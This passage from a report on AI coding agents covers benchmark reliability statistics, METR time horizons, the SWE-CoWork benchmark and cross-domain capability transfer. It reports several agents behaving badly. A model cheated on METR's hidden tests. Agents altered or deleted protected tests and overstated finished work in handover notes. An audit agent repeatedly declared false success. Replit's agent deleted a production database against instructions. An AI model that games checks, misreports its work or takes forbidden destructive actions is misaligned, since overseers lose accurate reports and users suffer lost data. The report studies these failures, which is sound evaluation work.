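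### How much a clean record proves

A model that passed all 12 of GitBench's rebase items could still have a true success rate as low as 78% (the one-sided 95% lower bound), because a model with that rate would pass all 12 about 5% of the time. The best models passed 11, which lowers that bound to 66%.

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, and n is fairly large, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails.

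A model with an 80% chance of passing a GitBench item would pass all three default trials about half the time. GitKraken's "stable pass" label for items passed in all three trials is therefore weak evidence that the model is dependable.

The runs also need to cover enough different tasks. Running the same 12 rebases 25 times each gives 300 runs, but they say little about the thirteenth rebase. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty in an average when a tester runs each of M tasks N times:

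variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ N) ÷ M

Here, the variance within a task is p(1 − p). Take the agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the others 60% of the time. Its variance between tasks is 0.04 and its average variance within a task is 0.12. A tester who can afford 50 runs gets these standard errors:

| Runs | Standard error of the average |
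|---|---|
| 10 tasks, five runs each | 8.0 points |
| 50 tasks, one run each | 5.7 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | 6.3 points |

One run on each of 50 tasks gives a better estimate of an agent's average success rate than any number of runs on ten tasks. But one run per task can't show which tasks the agent solves dependably, so measuring reliability requires many tasks and several runs of each.

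### What repeated runs have found

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 coding tasks. Engineers from Toptal's talent network wrote the tasks for codebases they knew, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. A run can earn partial credit, but it gets full credit only if it meets every requirement.

| Model | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
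|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. If Opus 5.5 had the same 26.6% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 79 tasks at least once and probably none in all five runs. It solved 47 at least once and 9 in all five, so its chance of success varies a lot from task to task.

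GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, solving 15 of its 36 tasks (42%) every time, compared with 19% for Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 suits users who can check several attempts, while Astra suits those who need a single attempt to be right. The advice about Astra is doubtful for an unfamiliar task, because Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely to earn full credit on any one run. Astra's consistency is more useful when similar tasks recur, because a developer can learn which ones it handles and rely on it for those.

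These tasks are harder than ordinary work because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose them to be difficult for current models. About four in five runs by the two leading models earned at least 40% of the credit. But the researchers excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer whose model ran out of steps in the middle of a rebase would count that as a failure.

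In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent's chance of success varied even more from task to task. Over eight runs of each of 128 tasks, it never solved 83, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. If its chance had been 19.5% on every task, which was its overall success rate, it would have had mixed results on about 105. When the agent failed a task, it was usually one it couldn't do at all, so retrying would seldom have helped.

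In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether consistency has improved as models have become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA tests general research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. For each task, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

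Outcome consistency remained low. Rabanser and colleagues also combined it with other measures, such as how well an agent handles reworded instructions and how well its confidence predicts its errors, into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

The study found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggests that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But a model that fails every time also gets a perfect score under the consistency formula, which may account for part of the result. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether later models are more consistent.

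Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents identical requests several times. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average agreement score of 0.87, but the details they passed to those tools varied more, with a score of 0.69. In Git, such a detail can decide the outcome. For example, `git checkout --ours prices.py` and `git checkout --theirs prices.py` differ by one word but keep opposite sides of the conflict.

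Recent models' scores can still vary widely when they repeat the same task. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked 19 formulations of an underwater adhesive five times, and its score ranged from 0.238 to 0.975. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild circuits from experiments, two runs of the same task differed by about 15 points on average for Astra and 16 for Opus 5.5. The gaps narrowed to 11 and 7 points in a version that gave more guidance about what the circuit should do. Clearer instructions might also make agents more consistent at rebasing, but neither study tested that.

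### What a wrong resolution costs

An agent that leaves difficult conflicts for a person may be more useful than one that tries to resolve every conflict. Schesch and Ernst, whose Merge-Bench scores one conflict at a time, consider a wrong resolution worse than none. They write that if a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a right one does good, all the models they tested do more harm than good.

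The paper's table of Java results contains an exception. The balance in the fourth column below is the share of matching code minus twice the share of different code. The last column shows how much harm a wrong resolution can do, relative to the benefit of a right one, before the model does more harm than good.

| Model | Same code as the developer | Different code | Balance if errors cost double | Break-even cost |
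|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | −5.7 | 1.8 |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | −15.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | −4.0 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | +3.9 | 2.2 |

Grok 4 matched the developer least often of these four, but it left 42.4% of the conflicts unresolved and ended with a small positive balance. None of the other 17 models in the Java table has a positive balance. Across all 11 languages, Schesch and Ernst's claim holds for each of the six models they tested, including Grok 4, whose balance is −10.1. In Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a better choice than Grok 4 if a wrong resolution did less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one did good.

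This calculation counts all different code as wrong, although Schesch and Ernst describe it only as possibly incorrect. If one in 18 of Gemini's different answers in Java were acceptable, its balance would rise to zero. Across all the languages, about one in four would have to be acceptable.

A later study, *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), suggests that many more than one in 18 could be acceptable. It used a model as a judge, which rated about 55% of the models' resolutions as matching the developer's. When checked against human labels, the judge accepted only 64.6% of the resolutions that people had accepted. If it missed the same share of acceptable answers from the models, the true figure would be about 85%. The judge also accepted four of five resolutions that weren't valid Java. A compiler would have rejected those, so a model judge shouldn't replace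 ordinary checks.

The assumption that a wrong resolution loses twice as much as a right one saves is also only an example. Suppose a conflict takes ten minutes to resolve by hand. A right resolution saves those ten minutes. A wrong one loses 20 minutes if someone spends that long finding and undoing it, then spends the ten minutes they would have needed anyway to resolve the conflict. That ratio is plausible for an error that the tests catch the same day, but far too low for one that leads the shop to charge customers for cancelled items.

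Schesch and colleagues had already used this kind of calculation in 2024 to compare conventional merge tools. They ran each tool on about 6,000 Java merges and checked the results with the projects' tests. Spork, a tool that parses the code, produced the most correct merges but also 643 incorrect ones, compared with 157 for Git. Spork ranked first if an incorrect merge was no worse than a conflict left for a person. If an incorrect merge was six times as bad, developers would have been better off merging everything by hand. Schesch and colleagues didn't measure how bad incorrect merges are compared with conflicts and left that to future research.

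The results also show how much error developers already accept. When Git merged without reporting a conflict, the merged code failed its tests 5.4% of the time, even though both sides had passed their tests before the merge.

### Thresholds for different kinds of work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable without supervision. For rebasing, the reliability needed depends on who checks the result and what happens if it is wrong.

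If a person reads every resolution before accepting it, even a fairly unreliable model can save time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.6% of the Java conflicts and matched the developer on 62.5%. Reviewing its work would save time if a review took less than about 65% of the time it takes to resolve the conflict by hand. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake and redoes those conflicts from scratch. A reviewer who skims will miss some mistakes, particularly when the code looks tidy and the tests pass.

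An agent can also work alone on a spare branch, where someone can discard a bad result. The agent is worth using if its expected gains exceed its expected losses. If the loss from a failed rebase is c times the gain from a successful one, the success rate has to exceed c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a failure, relative to the gain | Success rate needed | Rate per conflict, with ten conflicts | Runs without a failure needed to show it |
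|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 96.0% | 8 |
| 10 | 91% | 99.1% | 32 |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% | 302 |

The third column assumes independent steps, and the last column uses the same 95% standard as before. The first row may be realistic for a rebase that fails its tests and is never merged. But a spare branch makes an error reversible only if someone notices the error. Once the team has merged the branch and built on it, a lost change is much harder to repair.

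If the agent can overwrite a shared branch or release the code without supervision, one failure might cancel out the gains from a hundred successes. The last row then applies, and few teams will run 302 test rebases, let alone repeat them whenever they switch models. Some losses don't fit this calculation. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. For such actions, having the harness require a person's approval makes more sense than waiting for a high enough success rate.

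### How often people get it wrong

People also make mistakes when they merge, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to match them, but researchers have measured those mistakes only indirectly.

Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality*, studied 36,122 merges in 143 open-source Java projects. They found that 19.32% had conflicts, and that code involved in a conflict was twice as likely to have a bug. When two changes to the program's logic overlapped, the code was 26 times as likely to have a bug as code from other conflicts. (Brindescu and colleagues call these "semantic" conflicts, but Git does report them, unlike the one in the shop's `invoice.py`.)

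These ratios don't show that the developers resolved the conflicts badly. *An Empirical Examination of the Relationship Between Code Smells and Merge Conflicts* found that badly designed code was three times as likely to be involved in a conflict. Such code may contain more bugs regardless of how anyone merges it.

Two studies of Apache projects are more reassuring. *How (Not) to Find Bugs*, which covers 29 projects, found that merges with conflicts were no more likely to introduce bugs than ordinary commits. In a thesis on 39 projects, Amaral found that 3.62% of merges with conflicts had apparently introduced a bug. Both used SZZ, a method that starts from bug fixes and traces the corrected lines back to the commits that introduced them. It misses bugs that nobody has fixed, and it sometimes traces a bug to the wrong commit.

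If 3.62% were the true human error rate, an agent would need to resolve about 99.6% of conflicts correctly to match it on a ten-conflict rebase. That target may be too strict, because many of the merges in Amaral's data probably had fewer than ten conflicts and SZZ will have missed some of the errors. Merge-Bench can't provide a better estimate of human accuracy, because its answer key is the developers' resolutions, so developers would score 100% by definition.

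## What does multi-step repository work reveal about autonomy?

An agent is autonomous to the extent that it can finish a job without someone choosing the steps, supplying missing facts or catching errors. This definition concerns ability rather than permission. If a team blocks its agent from overwriting shared branches, the agent has less freedom but is just as good at rebasing.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to rebase the shop's `invoices` branch onto main. The developer might then have to supply a missing fact, such as that invoices should use the same tax rate as the checkout page, or catch an error afterwards, such as invoices that leave out the tax. But an agent that notices the fact is missing and asks the right colleague isn't failing, since a human employee might do the same.

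### What repository work tests

Most coding benchmarks test whether an agent can choose its own steps. In a SWE-bench task, the agent decides which files to read, what to change and when to stop. It also has to catch its own errors, because nobody reviews its work before the hidden tests run. But the benchmarks rarely test whether an agent can find information missing from the task description. SWE-Bench Pro's rewritten issues, for example, already contain the information the agent needs, which makes the scoring fairer but removes a common difficulty of real work.

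These benchmarks hardly test some parts of a developer's work. Someone else has already chosen the goal, so the agent never has to decide whether a bug is worth fixing. It usually has no colleagues. Almost every task has an automatic check, unlike much real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals may change while people work on a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

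### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how large a job an agent can finish alone. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks, especially long ones, it estimates the time instead.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and software scores each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten to twenty.
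4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80%.

A five-hour horizon means the tasks take a person five hours, not that the model can work for that long. The model may need far less time or more.

The 50% and 80% points together determine the whole curve. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

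Here, b measures how steeply the curve falls. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure that Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* also lists. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures make b about 0.58, so the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. Other points on the curve follow from the formula:

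| Time the task takes a person | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but it reached nine in ten only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. The shop's rebase might take a developer half an hour, which is near the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, although METR's tasks aren't rebases and the model could be better or worse at rebasing.

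A shallow curve also means that a task's length is a poor guide to whether the model can do it. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. The ends of the curve are less certain than the middle, because a few unusual failures on short tasks can flatten the curve a lot.

The 50% horizon can also exaggerate the difference between two models. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The choice of threshold affects the trend less over a longer series of models. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out that the 80% horizons are shorter but have also grown exponentially.

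### Where the measurements stand now

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated its estimates, most of which stayed within their earlier margins of error. Newer models soon reached the limits of this set too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about seven times Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, although the Opus 4.5 figure comes from the old set.

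The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it solves, or it can't tell at what task length the model's success rate crosses 50%. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often has to guess how long the very long ones would take a person. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still thinks her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

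The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had a further problem. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

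| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

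Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, makes the most sense for judging autonomy. If an agent gets the shop's rebase past a failing test by changing the expected total, the developer still has to restore the missing rule about cancelled items. But 11.3 hours may underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the shortcuts hadn't been there. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

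METR has since also relied on other kinds of evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing it on five tasks. One was a competition to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another involved judging conceptual arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, describes a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models continued to improve exponentially on some measures but were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.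 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test resembles choosing a goal more than fixing a reported bug does, so this result supports the view that coding benchmarks miss an important part of autonomy. A human success rate would make the result easier to interpret, because METR's staff would presumably reject many human designs too.

### What METR's tasks leave out

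METR lists several ways in which its original tasks differ from real ones. The list, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, includes automatic scoring, generous resources and little punishment for mistakes. The tasks also involve no other agents, so no colleague changes the main branch while the model is working.

Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were unusually slow, perhaps because the code was new to them, METR would overstate the models' horizons. He concludes that the benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is a reasonable objection to using a 16-hour horizon to predict job losses, but it doesn't explain why horizons have grown. METR scores all the models against the same human times, so slow participants would inflate every horizon, and newer models solve tasks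 that older ones failed.

### An agent with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, tests several things that METR's original tasks leave out. It contains 101 assignments in 101 real software projects. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each have particular responsibilities and know only some of the facts.

*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a handover text of about 200 words and can consult a project board, documents, old chats and past merge requests. On average, six colleagues hold the requirements it needs, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to question them, write and test the code, and leave a note about what it has finished. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines on average, across 60 files.

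| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

Opus 5.5 was much better at asking, sending on average 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for that part of the work. Even so, it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it often didn't follow up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question.

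Missing information wasn't the only obstacle. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start, each model's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for Astra, but neither completed any more assignments.

Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate, as they do over a long rebase, and one failed test fails an assignment. But if an assignment had ten independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 63% to 79% would raise the share of completed assignments from about 1% to 9%, so better information should have led to more completed assignments. It didn't, so most assignments probably contained something Astra couldn't get right even with clear instructions.

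The analysis of Opus 5.5's runs supports the same conclusion. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assignment.

The handover notes are the most worrying evidence for someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. Opus 5.5's notes reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, almost a third, failed their tests. Agents also altered or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests.

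The completion rate is weak evidence of how agents compare with people. A developer who had just joined a company would probably struggle to write 3,000 lines across 60 files in eight hours, even without having to question six colleagues first. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real ones might explain things better or forget to reply. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, so the counts of unanswered questions and similar failures may contain errors, but the test results don't depend on that classification.

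Other tests also show a gap between partly correct and finished work, though it can be smaller. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the payments company Stripe, which had agents connect software to its payment system. The average score was 78.1%, and 29.4% of runs passed every check.

### A successful port and a failed audit

Agents can sometimes finish jobs much larger than their time horizons suggest. One engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it has an interest in such projects looking successful. Still, a person would need far longer than 16 hours to port that much code.

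An attempt to audit a web application of more than a million lines went much worse. The application restarted for every request, and its developer wanted to switch to a server that would keep it running. This is faster, but it can leak information from one visitor's request into the next. The developer asked Claude Code to list every place where this could happen and write a test demonstrating each leak. They explained how to run code inside the application and gave an example of a leak, then did the same job by hand to see who would finish first.

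The developer finished in about four hours, despite stopping often to answer the agent's questions and correct it. After seven hours, the agent was still working and had already declared success several times. Its mistakes followed a pattern:

- It first searched for suspicious text and wrote two tests, both of which would have failed whether or not there was a leak.
- It then reported that the application contained no leaks of the kind in the developer's example, although the example itself was one.
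- After the developer pointed this out, it wrote scripts that produced an empty list, and took the empty list as proof that there was nothing to find.
- When a script turned out to be wrong, it tended to write a new one instead of repairing the old one.

After more corrections, it produced a list of a few hundred places to check. The developer's own script for this part of the job was about 40 lines long.

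The developer thought the agent trusted its own tools too much. A person writing such a script would usually first check that it finds a known result. The agent had a known result from the beginning but didn't use it. The same check would help in a rebase, where an agent searching the shop's code for remaining uses of `total` can first make sure the search finds the one in `invoice.py`.

The audit's instructions were fairly detailed, so a vague request doesn't explain the failure. But the two jobs were specified differently. In a port, the old program shows what the new one should do in almost any situation. For the audit, nobody had a complete list of leaks to compare with the agent's, because the audit was meant to produce one.

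Bun's port from Zig to Rust was easier to test than the audit, where a missing entry produced no error message. Many of Bun's tests are JavaScript programs, so developers can run them on both versions, and the Rust compiler rejects many mistakes before a test starts. A port also divides into small parts that agents can check separately. An agent with a time horizon of a few hours can therefore work through a job that would take a person months, as long as something catches its errors.

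The supervisors had different roles too. The port averaged almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could read closely, so most of the checking must have been automatic. In the audit, the developer repeatedly had to point out wrong results. The audit agent was less autonomous by the definition above, even though its job was much smaller.

Differences between the models may also have contributed. The developer used a version of Claude Opus and expected the result to change within a year. On its curve, Opus 4.5 has about a 53% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, so one failure at such a task isn't surprising. To find out how much the model mattered, someone would need to give the same audit to several generations of models.

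Neither case shows that the finished work was good. A port can pass its tests and still contain code that maintainers would reject, and the developer's list of leaks may have been incomplete. The developer also warned against concluding that agents don't help with programming. Agents wrote about 75% of the developer's merged code, by the developer's estimate, and most of what they wrote was tests and routine code.

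### How often people still step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

A logistic curve fitted to the two October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% success rate on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Two figures are too few for a reliable curve, but they suggest much shorter horizons than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

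In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's benchmark exaggerates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The figures above support the first claim. The second is less certain, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI's success rates also more than doubled in some categories in seven months, so performance on real work is improving too.

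The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those for starting training, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models.

Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. An intervention could be anything from approving a command to rescuing a failed run, and only the rescue would show a lack of ability. But counting all these tasks as autonomous successes would overstate how well the agents can work alone.

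People also remain in charge at Anthropic. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and found that most of the benefit came from researchers using models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

To compare agents' autonomy, researchers need to measure how much help each one receives on the same job. *SWE-Together* (2026) does this by turning recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into repeatable tasks. A simulated user follows the original developer's aims and steps in only under conditions based on the recording. *SWE-Together* scores the final code and separately measures how much correction the agent needed. With recordings of real rebases, the same method could show how often an agent resolves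 a conflict correctly by itself, how often it asks for help, and how often someone has to point out a mistake.

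## Does skill at software engineering carry over to other kinds of work?

A model that can rebase a branch might also be able to combine two lawyers' edits to the same contract. Both jobs require comparing two versions with an original, working out what each author wanted, and noticing the parts that no longer fit together. If training on code made a model better at the contract, that would be transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. Models that do well on coding tests usually do well on other tests too, but companies train their models on many subjects at once, so this pattern could appear with little or no transfer.

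### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranking on a coding test therefore predicts their ranking on a maths test almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding test.

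Some of these correlations rest on only five models. They also depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that include only recent models.

### One number for many benchmarks

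The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no tests in common, but they can be compared through other models that took both sets of tests.

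The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula for a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

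| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. An index of 150 therefore only places a model relative to others, and is not an absolute measure such as a percentage of human ability.

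The formula has no term for the kind of task. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at maths could get the same index as a model with the opposite strengths, and the formula would then predict the same scores for both. If many models were like this, the predictions would be far off and the index would be useless. But the predictions are close to the actual scores, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

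### What factor analyses find

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain the differences between models' scores. Psychologists have long used it on human test results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in those results. The share is often higher for language models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor. Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. But Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the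 structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

| Study | Models | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% (82% for all three) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 75% |
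| Krakauer | 19 | 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different methods, models and tests. Krakauer's 90%, for example, comes from only five benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that researchers haven't met the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Without a test of negotiating with a client, the analysis can't find a factor for negotiating.

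*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two factors in the 2023 study. So even the 2023 study found that models good at one thing tended to be good at others.

The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. It compared six possible structures for the models' abilities, including a single general ability and six unrelated abilities. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its predictions were only slightly better, but six unrelated abilities explained the correlations between benchmarks less well. On this view, a model's coding score reflects both its general ability and something specific to the coding test.

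Coding seems to belong to the common factor. In Epoch AI's analysis, SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23 in the first component, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In Krakauer's data, however, HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, had a correlation of just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. That figure may be based on as few as five models, so it could easily be a fluke.

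### Why correlation doesn't prove transfer

Suppose a company releases three models over three years. One team works on coding and another on maths. The models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a coding test and 25%, 45% and 75% on a maths test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, but this could happen even if neither team's work helped the other.

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want a model that can handle many kinds of work.

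Model size has a similar effect. Larger models generally do better on most tests, whatever their developers trained them to do. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores to size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that size explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In the study with three factors, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. If a large model beats a small one at both rebasing and contract law, its size may explain both results.

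One way to reduce these problems is to compare models of a similar age. Krakauer divided models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The drop might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the last period includes only four models, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

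Burnham found another sign of specialisation in the second-largest component, after the general one. A model scored higher on this component if it did well on tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks, and lower if it did well on tests of vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so he named the component "Claudiness". He takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result.

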